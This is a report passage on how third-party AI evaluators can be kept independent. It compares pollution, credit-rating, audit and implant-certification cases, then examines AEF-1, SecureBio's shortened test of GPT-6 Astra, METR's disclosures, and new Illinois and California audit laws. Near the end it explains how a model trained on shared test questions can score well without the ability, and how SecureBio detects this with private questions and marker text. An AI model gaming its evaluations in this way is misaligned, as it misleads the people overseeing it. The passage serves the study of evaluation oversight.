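A bond rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies once charged investors to read their ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

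*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose afterward until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't easily explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of those bonds as well.

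The average rise was modest, about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to S&P moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang, Stanford and Xie's 2011 summary of the research, which covers bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, estimates that this cut the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, either because it could expect a larger fee or because the issuer's credit was weak and a better rating was worth more to the issuer.

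Higher ratings from agencies paid by issuers may reflect better information rather than favouritism, because an issuer may show an agency it pays confidential plans and accounts that it would not show one working for investors. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, tested this by checking ratings against what later happened to the companies. More optimistic ratings from agencies that charged issuers predicted higher future profits, and these agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers. If they had merely been selling high ratings, their predictions should have got worse.

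The two findings can both be true, because better information could have made ratings more accurate on average while the fee still biased some of them. Weak issuers' ratings may have risen because those issuers had more private information to share, but it is harder to explain why that information would matter more when the fee is larger. The payment system was not randomly assigned in either study, and both cover a few years half a century ago.

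Later research gives some support to the suspicion about fees. In a footnote on the 2008 financial crisis, Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings from an issuer-paid agency with those from an investor-paid one. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its team closer to the business.

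Having investors pay for ratings does not remove the problem either. Some investors must set aside more capital to hold risky bonds, and a better rating lets them avoid this. The draft paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) finds that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which are the ones that investors seeking returns would want upgraded. Anyone who pays for an assessment may want a particular result if it affects which rules apply to them.

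### Company audits after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

American companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress kept that arrangement but changed who supervises the auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers, inspects and investigates audit firms and can fine or ban them. Most of the board's budget comes from fees on listed companies and brokers, so it does not need business from the audit firms it inspects. The act also moved the hiring of the auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors and restricted the other services auditors may sell to clients. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, though Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market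 regulator, had testified in favour of such a rule.

The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, often the riskier ones, read the working papers, question the staff and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They do not audit the company again, whereas the engineers in Gujarat measured the smoke themselves.

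Researchers cannot easily measure whether this improved audits, because every large American auditor came under inspection and nobody knows what the correct accounts would have been. The most useful comparison is between auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. These companies also need an audit that meets American rules, but some governments, including China's, refused for years to let the board inspect auditors on their territory. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. The inspectable auditors warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' profits showed fewer signs of manipulation. These differences were absent before inspections began.

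Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies that came under the inspection regime at different times. They found that share prices responded more strongly to surprising profit figures once the regime applied, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more, though investors can be mistaken. Lamoreaux's signs of audit quality are also indirect, and countries that admit American inspectors may differ from those that don't in ways that change over time. But the two studies reach similar conclusions by different methods, so inspection probably improved audits somewhat, even though clients still paid the auditors.

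Even after twenty years, the reform had not made poor audits rare. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, up from 40% a year earlier. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. The true rate across all audits is presumably lower, since inspectors look for audits likely to have problems. Insufficient evidence also does not mean that the accounts were wrong.

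One large firm, KPMG, also tried to defeat the inspections. With help from former employees of the board, its senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and went over the papers before the inspectors arrived. KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC $50 million in 2019. Random or secret selection makes a small number of checks effective, but it fails if the firm can get the list in advance. Inspectors often hope to work for the firms they inspect, which makes such leaks hard to rule out.

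### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. By the time French health officials discovered this in March 2010, surgeons had put PIP's implants into hundreds of thousands of women around the world. The company collapsed, and many patients sought compensation from its certifier, the German group TÜV Rheinland.

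Under European law, a manufacturer could sell implants only after a "notified body", a private certifier designated by a government, had approved them. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland in 1997 and paid its fees. The certifier had to assess PIP's quality system, examine the implants' design documents and visit periodically to check that the company was following the approved system. The EU directive allowed surprise visits but did not clearly require them. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited eight times, always by appointment. They did not test finished implants or look through the company's business records, where silicone purchases might have revealed the fraud.

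A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required of certifiers. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European court ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court accepted that certification exists to protect patients, but left the conditions under which they can claim damages from the certifier to national law.

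The German court dismissed the claim a few months later. It held that the patient had no rights under the contract between PIP and its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and saw no established warning sign that should have prompted the certifier to do more. In a 2020 case brought by a health insurer, the same court decided that the rules on certifiers protect patients and that a certifier that breaks them can in principle be liable. It sent that case back to a lower court to examine the facts.

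French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal then found in 2021 that the certifier had been negligent, and disputes over compensation continued. TÜV Rheinland has maintained throughout that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it too.

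The litigation provides little evidence on whether the fee made TÜV Rheinland lenient, because the main legal question was what it had to check. PIP's staff knew when the inspectors were coming and could hide the evidence, so an inspector paid by the state might also have missed the fraud if it had made only the same eight visits. Payment may still have had an indirect effect, because a certifier competing for customers has little reason to offer surprise inspections that the law does not demand and its rivals do not make. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires certifiers to make at least one surprise visit every five years and to test samples of what the factory produces.

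Liability came late and differed by country, even though the certifier, the manufacturer and the eight visits were the same. A certifier planning its inspections in 2005 could hardly have predicted how much it would have to pay for missing a fraud, and a penalty this uncertain is a poor substitute for having someone check the certifier's work at the time.

### How the cases compare

The next table divides the arrangements by the powers that the report has used for AI evaluators.

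| Case | Who chose the inspector | Who paid | Who directed the work | Who could sanction the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Court rules fixed what to measure | The regulator, which rarely knew of a false report; the plant, by hiring another auditor |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The same court rules | The regulator, informed by back-checks; lower pay for inaccuracy in year two |
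| Bond ratings after 1974 | The issuer | The issuer | The agency | Mainly clients and investors, by ignoring the agency |
| US company audits after 2002 | The client's audit committee | The client | The auditor, under the board's standards | The public board and the SEC; the client, by changing auditor |
| PIP implants | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The certifier, within the EU directive | The authorities that designated it; courts, after patients were harmed |

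Gujarat's old system is the most instructive case for anyone drafting standards. It limited repeat business, required professional qualifications and threatened the loss of a certificate, but 29% of readings were still false reports of compliance. The rules and penalties did little while nobody remeasured the smoke. In the American case, checks by a body that does not work for the client seem to have helped, even though the client still paid the inspector.

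Payment may still matter. The one arrangement with a large, well-measured improvement changed who paid the inspectors, how they were chosen and how their work was checked, all at the same time. Gujarat's later version kept random assignment and a fixed fee, but it made the plants pay again and dropped the back-checks. Without figures on false reports under that version, it is hard to tell how much either change mattered.

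### Where AI evaluation differs

The Gujarat experiment had hundreds of plants and dozens of interchangeable audit firms. An auditor who angered one plant lost almost nothing, because a lottery decided the next assignment. AI evaluation has few buyers, and Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that the whole practice relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Even if someone other than the developers assigned the evaluators, each evaluator would soon be assigned to the same developer again and would still need its cooperation to get access, whereas a plant in Gujarat that refused an audit risked losing its water and electricity.

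Evaluators aren't interchangeable either. A biology specialist couldn't usefully test a model's hacking skills, so a lottery would have to run within each speciality, where there may be only two or three competent firms. Duflo and colleagues address part of this difficulty by suggesting assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. That seems right for evaluators who must learn a developer's training systems, but a longer assignment also gives the two sides more time to grow close.

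AI evaluation methods are also less settled. Gujarat's auditors and the engineers who checked them used the same equipment and standard procedures, and the law set a numerical limit on smoke. Accountants have written auditing standards, so an inspector can point to the step that an auditor missed. Kalkar and colleagues describe AI evaluation methods as still maturing, and two capable teams may reasonably disagree about how to test whether a model would deceive its users, so an evaluator accused of poor work can often reply that no accepted rule required anything better.

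The most important difference from AI evaluation is that a plant emits a certain quantity of particles on a given day, which a second engineer can measure again in a back-check, with some error. No comparable measurement exists for what an AI model can do, because the result depends on how skilfully and how long someone tries to draw the ability out. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model could not complete a hacking exercise, and a second team succeeds by writing better instructions. The second result is closer to the truth, but it doesn't show whether the first evaluator was dishonest, careless or merely less skilled. If the second team also fails, both may have missed the same ability.

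The statistical argument that made back-checks so effective in Gujarat is weaker for AI evaluations. An honest auditor's errors in Gujarat should fall on both sides of the true value, so repeatedly low readings were a sign of cheating. Honest AI evaluators err mostly in one direction, by missing abilities that a model has, so one would expect a run of low results from an honest evaluator with too little time as well as from a dishonest one. Paying evaluators by how closely they match a second team would be risky for the same reason, since both teams could match by running the same easy tests.

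Some of an evaluator's claims do have a true value, such as which version of the model it tested, how many attempts it made, on how many days, and how often the model succeeded. A second team with access to the records can check all of these and rerun the tests on a stored copy of the model. In one respect this is easier than checking a factory, because the copy stays the same, while a factory may burn different fuel by the time the engineers arrive. A model may answer the same question differently each time, but enough repetitions will show whether the reported success rate was plausible.

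Such a check resembles the American inspections of auditors' papers more than the Gujarat back-checks. It could expose an evaluator that invented results or left out alarming ones, but it would not show whether the tests were good enough to find the danger. The developer would also have to keep the tested version and let a second team use it, and under current arrangements the developer decides whether to do either.

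## Do voluntary standards bind evaluators and developers?

AI evaluators had no shared written standard comparable to the accountants' until 4 December 2025, when the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions with a checklist. The evaluators wrote it themselves. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to the *Governance* page on Transluce's website. METR helped launch the Forum, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and SecureBio helped write the standard.

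### What AEF-1 asks for

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several of AEF-1's conditions, which are written as statements about a finished evaluation. One is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Another is that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The checklist adds narrower questions, such as whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

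SecureBio has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will launch, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they may not remove a result for being unfavourable. If SecureBio removes something, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. It also lists the versions it tested and when it had access, and says if that access was insufficient.

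These terms are better for readers than those of the older OpenAI contracts, but they do not rule out developers paying evaluators. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. It discloses which companies pay and never accepts money that depends on the result. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) goes further, arguing that evaluators should be fairly compensated for their work. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, regards the contract itself as a possible conflict of interest.

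Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1. METR has filled in the checklist for at least two of its reports, and Transluce promised to do so for its pilot at OpenAI. No developer seems to have adopted the standard, although many of its conditions depend on the developer. An evaluator can promise to disclose its funding, but it needs the developer to give it another two weeks or a version of the model without safeguards.

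The evaluator completes its own checklist. There is no sign that the Forum checks the answers against contracts or access records, or that it has a penalty for false answers, though it could presumably expel a member. In practice, AEF-1 helps a careful reader judge an evaluation but doesn't stop anyone from selling one that fails to meet the standard.

### Four days with Astra

SecureBio tested the biological abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio noted in its disclosure that an independent evaluation under AEF-1 often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI had agreed to five. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and received "4 business days (6 calendar days)", a fifth of the 20 days. It had earlier had access to early versions of GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from April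 2 to 9.

It is unclear whether anyone broke a rule. SecureBio probably didn't, because 20 days is what an evaluation often needs, which leaves room for shorter ones, and SecureBio disclosed both the shortfall and the narrower scope. OpenAI never adopted the standard, so it can't have broken it. By SecureBio's account, OpenAI gave it one day less than the agreed five, but the public doesn't know why, or whether the five days were contractually binding.

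If the standards were binding, SecureBio would have to sue over one day of access, and the defendant would be a company whose next model it hopes to test. It would also struggle to prove a financial loss, since a shorter test probably cost it less to run. Members of the public have the most to lose from a hurried biology test, but they have no claim under the agreement.

OpenAI seems to have faced no penalty for releasing Astra. On 30 October it corrected one of SecureBio's results in the system card. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the correction lowered Astra's score on the World Class Bio test from 61.6% to 59.2%. In the original run, Astra could search the web but the models it was compared with could not. The change was small, and nobody has linked the mistake to the short testing period, but a team with time to repeat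 its runs would have been more likely to notice it.

SecureBio could have turned the work down. In its published practices, it reserves the right to decline an evaluation when the protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate, but it includes no similar provision for lack of time. When access is insufficient, SecureBio commits to saying so in the report. This approach is defensible, because four days of testing by specialists can still find a danger, and a refusal would have left readers with less evidence about Astra.

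Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in the same NPR report that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

Evaluators could gain some of that power by jointly refusing jobs that give them too little time. If only one specialist insists on 20 days, the developer can hire a competitor that accepts five, but if every competent specialist insisted, the developer would have to grant the time or release the model without testing by any of them. AEF-1 would be a natural basis for a joint pledge, but the pledge would have to make 20 days a condition of taking the job. A developer that isn't required to have its model tested could still launch without their tests, and might do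 so if a rival were about to launch first.

### METR's conflict policy and the job talks

In addition to AEF-1, METR has its own conflict-of-interest policy, which commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. Its disclosures have been unusually frank. In one report, METR wrote that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with staff at the companies.

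The policy faced a harder case in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had invited METR to study how quickly its models were improving and how much of the improvement came from using AI in its own research. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October, almost three times the 20 business days in AEF-1. METR interviewed staff and saw results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

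One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, as Bak-Coleman points out. The answer was correct because discussing a job is not employment. The checklist had no question that covered this conflict of interest. METR disclosed the talks alongside the report, which is how Bak-Coleman could write about them.

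The conflict is still serious, mainly because of what Anthropic removed from the report. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company took out most of the evidence that METR had found most useful for its conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal, and they have little means of checking whether an evaluator hoping for a job read the data too generously.

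Anthropic had a plausible reason for the redactions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. He also said that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions".

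It isn't obvious which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred. A finding that the company is improving its models twice as fast as before might please investors but alarm regulators. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers also disagreed on some points, so one person could hardly have settled the answer alone. The same talks about a job would be more worrying in a study where the developer would more clearly prefer one result, such as a study of whether a model is safe enough to sell.

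### Does AEF-1 have loopholes?

After Bak-Coleman published his first article on the Forum in November, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. His second article, published on 3 December, argues that AEF-1 is long but has many gaps, and that it ignores what other fields have learned about conflicts of interest. He notes that the standard medical-journal policy is about a page long.

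Bak-Coleman claims that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of the conflicts of interest in his story about two rag dolls, Andy and his sister Ann. Andy co-founds an AI company with Ann, gives her his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. Their father has also invested in the AI company. While Andy is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary. He fears that an unfavourable report would lose him both the job and any future evaluations, so he writes a favourable one.

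AEF-1 also has a general condition that the evaluator disclose any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. This probably covers more than Bak-Coleman's examples suggest, and an honest Andy would have to mention nearly everything in the story. But it leaves Andy to decide what is relevant, so if he leaves something out, he can say he did not think it mattered. A specific question is harder to avoid, because if he answers it falsely, the Forum can prove that the answer was false.

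Two METR reports suggest that this difference has practical effects. METR disclosed the job talks in November, although no question required it to. But in May it had published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies and credited a researcher who had recently left OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's checklist does not mention the researcher's earlier job. METR may have thought the job irrelevant, or easy for readers to find, since the researcher had written publicly about the move. If the checklist had asked about recent employment, METR would not have had to decide whether the job was worth mentioning. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and AEF-1 could copy that rule.

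Bak-Coleman also describes a researcher who advised OpenAI on AI persuasion, contributed to the GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that tested GPT-4o's behaviour in conversations about mental health. This case is weaker because the subjects differ, although the system card and the report covered the same model. Disclosing the earlier work would still have taken almost no effort.

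Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 bars the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar that developer's rival from doing so. It only requires the evaluator to disclose any shares the rival holds. The gap is odd because the question about simultaneous employment does cover direct competitors. His example is Goodfire, which works inside OpenAI and in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1.

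A competitor's stake in an evaluator also gives the evaluator a reason to be too harsh on the developer or to pass on its secrets, whereas the usual fear is leniency. OpenAI has a strong incentive to guard against both dangers, and it knew whom it was hiring. The risk to the public is mainly that a harsh finding would be easy to dismiss. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has since taken a stricter position for embedded evaluators, opposing ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, though it would probably still allow a small investment like Anthropic's.

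Bak-Coleman complains that the standard is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues. The checklist's specific questions would not cover shares held by a sister, as in the story of the dolls. Evaluators can still report such ties under the general condition, as METR did when it disclosed "close personal relationships". But METR named no one, so a reader cannot tell whether an evaluator is married to the head of a safety team or is friends with an accountant. More detail would intrude on the privacy of people who are often junior. One compromise would be to state how senior the other person is and whether they work on the model under test.

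His criticism about future access is the hardest to answer with a better checklist, because every evaluator that wants to test a developer's next model has this conflict and a question about it would always get the same answer. METR has disclosed the conflict, but that did not remove it. At least one case is encouraging. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR judged that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR the access for the study described above. McCandlish says the preparations had begun earlier in the year, so Anthropic may already have been committed, but it evidently did not break off the work over a bad review.

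Evaluators' best general defence is that the field is too small for strict rules. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for licensed verification bodies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that assesses safety-critical systems, said in the same NPR report that evaluators need expertise and that "their careers have crossed" with those of the people they assess. METR likewise says its policy balances "required skills and potential bias".

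This is a good argument against excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer, but not against asking about recent jobs and current job offers, because disclosure doesn't make an expert unavailable. An evaluator could also adopt an intermediate rule, like the one for American heart specialists who write treatment guidelines. Specialists with ties to a company whose product is affected, or to its competitor, may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendation. Under the same rule, a former OpenAI engineer could explain to her colleagues how the training system works, and they would decide what the report concludes.

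### The stricter terms in *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed much tougher rules a month after AEF-1 appeared. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, among them Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. Contributors did not have to agree with every claim, but some of the people who run the voluntary standard evidently know what a stricter one might contain.

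The paper recommends requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and imposing cooling-off periods on people who move between developers and auditors. It also recommends standardised terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Under its proposals, auditors could set their own criteria, and companies could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. Company boards would receive the full, unredacted report.

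Standard terms would have helped SecureBio. If every qualified biology evaluator worked under a contract that specified 20 business days, OpenAI could not have got five by going to another one. The terms would have the same effect as a joint refusal, but evaluators would not have to organise one for each launch.

A cooling-off period affects the employee who has the conflict of interest, while penalties on an evaluator fall on a company she may already have left. To use invented figures, suppose an evaluator's employee earns $150,000 and a developer offers her $600,000, the same fourfold increase as in Bak-Coleman's story. She would gain $450,000 in the first year, and if her lenient report later came to light, her former employer would be the one to lose clients. If she had to wait a year before joining the developer, with a one in three chance that the job would still be open, her expected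 gain would fall to $150,000. The rule would deter her less if the developer were willing to hold the job for her.

Cooling-off periods also have a drawback that the paper, which states its terms only briefly, does not resolve. A researcher who leaves a developer knows its systems best in the first year, when the rule would keep her from evaluating them. In a field of a few dozen organisations, this could exclude many of the people most able to find a hidden problem. Letting recent employees advise but not decide would keep some of that knowledge. The rule for people moving from evaluator to developer would do readers much less harm, because the evaluator loses the person whether she starts her new job now or next year. It would probably need the developer's agreement or a law, since an evaluator has little power over someone who has resigned.

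To enforce auditing standards, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the American board that inspects the auditors of public companies. The government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards, and auditors could lose their accreditation. Losing it would matter only if someone required an accredited auditor, so Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, which would make the standards partly mandatory.

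### What developers and governments have written

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has also described how outside assessments should work. It presents its 2025 report as an outline of practices among its member firms, which they would apply "where appropriate". That wording is reasonable for sharing practices but a poor basis for a complaint, because a developer that allows an evaluator four days can say that a longer test was not appropriate.

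In July 2026, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published guidance for third-party evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes these evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. Developers may give guidance from ten governments more weight than a standard from their own contractors, but such a document does not by itself create a penalty for ignoring it.

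### Who would enforce each code?

The table shows how far each code meets the four requirements for an enforced standard.

| Code | Written rule | Who could detect a breach | Sanction | Who has a reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Yes, much of it a duty to disclose | The developer; outsiders, for facts already public | None known; perhaps expulsion from the Forum | Other members, whose reputation suffers too |
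| SecureBio's practices | Yes | Its own staff and its clients | Lost reputation | SecureBio |
| METR's conflict policy | Yes, with room for judgement | METR; outsiders, for facts already public | METR's authority over its staff | METR, which depends on being trusted |
| Frontier Model Forum's practices | Loose | Evaluators, within their confidentiality terms | None known | Nobody outside the companies |
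| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Proposed | The proposed auditor of auditors | Loss of accreditation | The same body, if it does not depend on the firms it inspects |

The four codes in use depend on the good faith of whoever adopted them. That good faith has some value, since SecureBio published an embarrassing fact about a major client's launch and METR disclosed a conflict that its checklist did not cover. An evaluator that wanted to deceive its readers would have done neither, and AEF-1 would have done little to stop it.

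SecureBio also has one rule that it can police without help. Developers may not train their models on its test questions, since a model trained on the answers would score well without having the ability being tested. SecureBio keeps some questions private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the shared ones. If a model scores 80% on the shared questions and 50% on equally difficult private ones, it has probably been trained on the shared questions. SecureBio also puts marker text in its tests so it can search for leaks. Comparing scores can reveal a breach that only the developer would otherwise know about, though SecureBio would still have to decide what to do about it.

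So far the most active outside enforcer of AEF-1 has been Bak-Coleman, a critic who writes a blog. He worked from published CVs, investment announcements and METR's own disclosures. He could find out where a researcher used to work, but not how many days SecureBio had with Astra if SecureBio had not reported it. A less candid evaluator could have left that number out.

The Forum could check some of this itself at little cost by picking a few completed checklists at random each year and asking the evaluators for their contracts, access records and lists of their staff's recent employers. It would need developers to relax their confidentiality clauses and reviewers from outside its membership, since twelve organisations that share staff and clients are badly placed to inspect one another. Members that report honestly would have a good reason to support such checks, because readers currently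 can't distinguish their checklists from those of an evaluator that simply ticked the boxes.

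## What can the law enforce against an evaluator?

A government can bar an evaluator from the market even if the evaluator's clients are happy with its work. In the summer of 2026, Illinois passed a law that will make large AI developers hire an outside auditor every year, and California passed one that will register AI auditors and give some of them an official designation. Both laws mainly concern auditors who check a company's practices and controls, so many evaluators who only test models may fall outside them.

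### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 7 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers must hire an outside auditor every year if they train the largest models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) describes this requirement as a first, with no counterpart in California or New York.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits payment that depends on the results and prohibits either party from having a "financial interest" in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", but a shareholding surely counts, so Anthropic could not hire Goodfire as its auditor while it owned shares in Goodfire. OpenAI could still hire Goodfire, because the rule does not cover an auditor's ties to its client's rivals.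 It is less clear whether ordinary business counts, such as Accenture's work selling Claude to its clients. If a court decided that only investments count, this rule would not stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic, though someone could still argue that the audit was not independent.

The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and reported on its new models as the Act requires. Mowshowitz complained that none of OpenAI's embedded evaluators checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments. From 2028, an auditor will have to check this. But the Act leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, and the auditor does not have to judge whether the commitments are good enough, so a company that promises little can pass easily.

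The Act gives the auditor a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can forbid notes or copies. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact the report only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. A developer therefore cannot suppress the whole report, whereas OpenAI could under the contract terms it published in 2025.

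The state's Attorney General can sue a developer that violates the Act for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and for OpenAI or Anthropic the share is far smaller. The penalty section sets no penalty for an auditor that certifies a false report. The lead auditor has to sign the report, which would help to establish responsibility in a fraud case, but the Act gives the state no way to ban that auditor from the next year's audit. It also gives members of the public no right to sue.

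A developer that fails to obtain an independent audit can be liable, so it has some reason to check its auditor for conflicts of interest. It has little reason to check for leniency, since a lenient audit that meets the formal requirements protects it from a penalty.

State officials may find leniency hard to detect. They receive the redacted report, and if they ask for access to it, the developer may still make the permitted redactions. The Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests, which suggests that officials may sometimes obtain them, but it does not expressly let officials demand them. An official who reads only the published report is in much the same position as the regulators in Gujarat who read audit reports without remeasuring the smoke.

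The Act's whistleblower protection does not cover reports to outside auditors. It protects safety employees only when they report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate. An engineer dismissed for telling the auditor about an ignored warning would have to rely on some other law.

### California regulates the auditors themselves

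California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The stricter one, AB 1405, prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer followed its safety framework probably qualifies, because California already requires large developers to follow theirs. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen probably does not, because it examines the model rather than the company's controls. SecureBio might therefore never have to register for the kind of work it did on Astra.

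For the audits it covers, AB 1405 closes several of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. Nobody working on an audit may seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the audited company until the work is over. This rule would have barred the METR evaluator's talks with Anthropic if METR's study had been a covered audit. Someone who leaves a company must wait 12 months before auditing anything they were materially responsible for there. An auditor may not evaluate a system that it designed or operated for the client, or accept an audit if it has any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The law expressly includes business relationships, so Accenture would find its ties to Anthropic harder to defend in California than in Illinois. Reasonable pay for the audit is not by itself a conflict.

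Legislators weakened one of these rules before they passed the bill. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. In the final version the ban ends with the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the developer can start negotiating the next day and still has a reason to please the developer while writing the report.

The auditor must also describe the limits of its work, including anything in scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its access. SecureBio voluntarily disclosed that it had only four days with Astra. A registered auditor would have to report a comparable gap, but only to the audited company. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the audit, so customers and researchers would learn of the gap only if the company released the report or another law required it to.

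Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, it must give them notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Auditors have to keep their supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could reconstruct an old audit.

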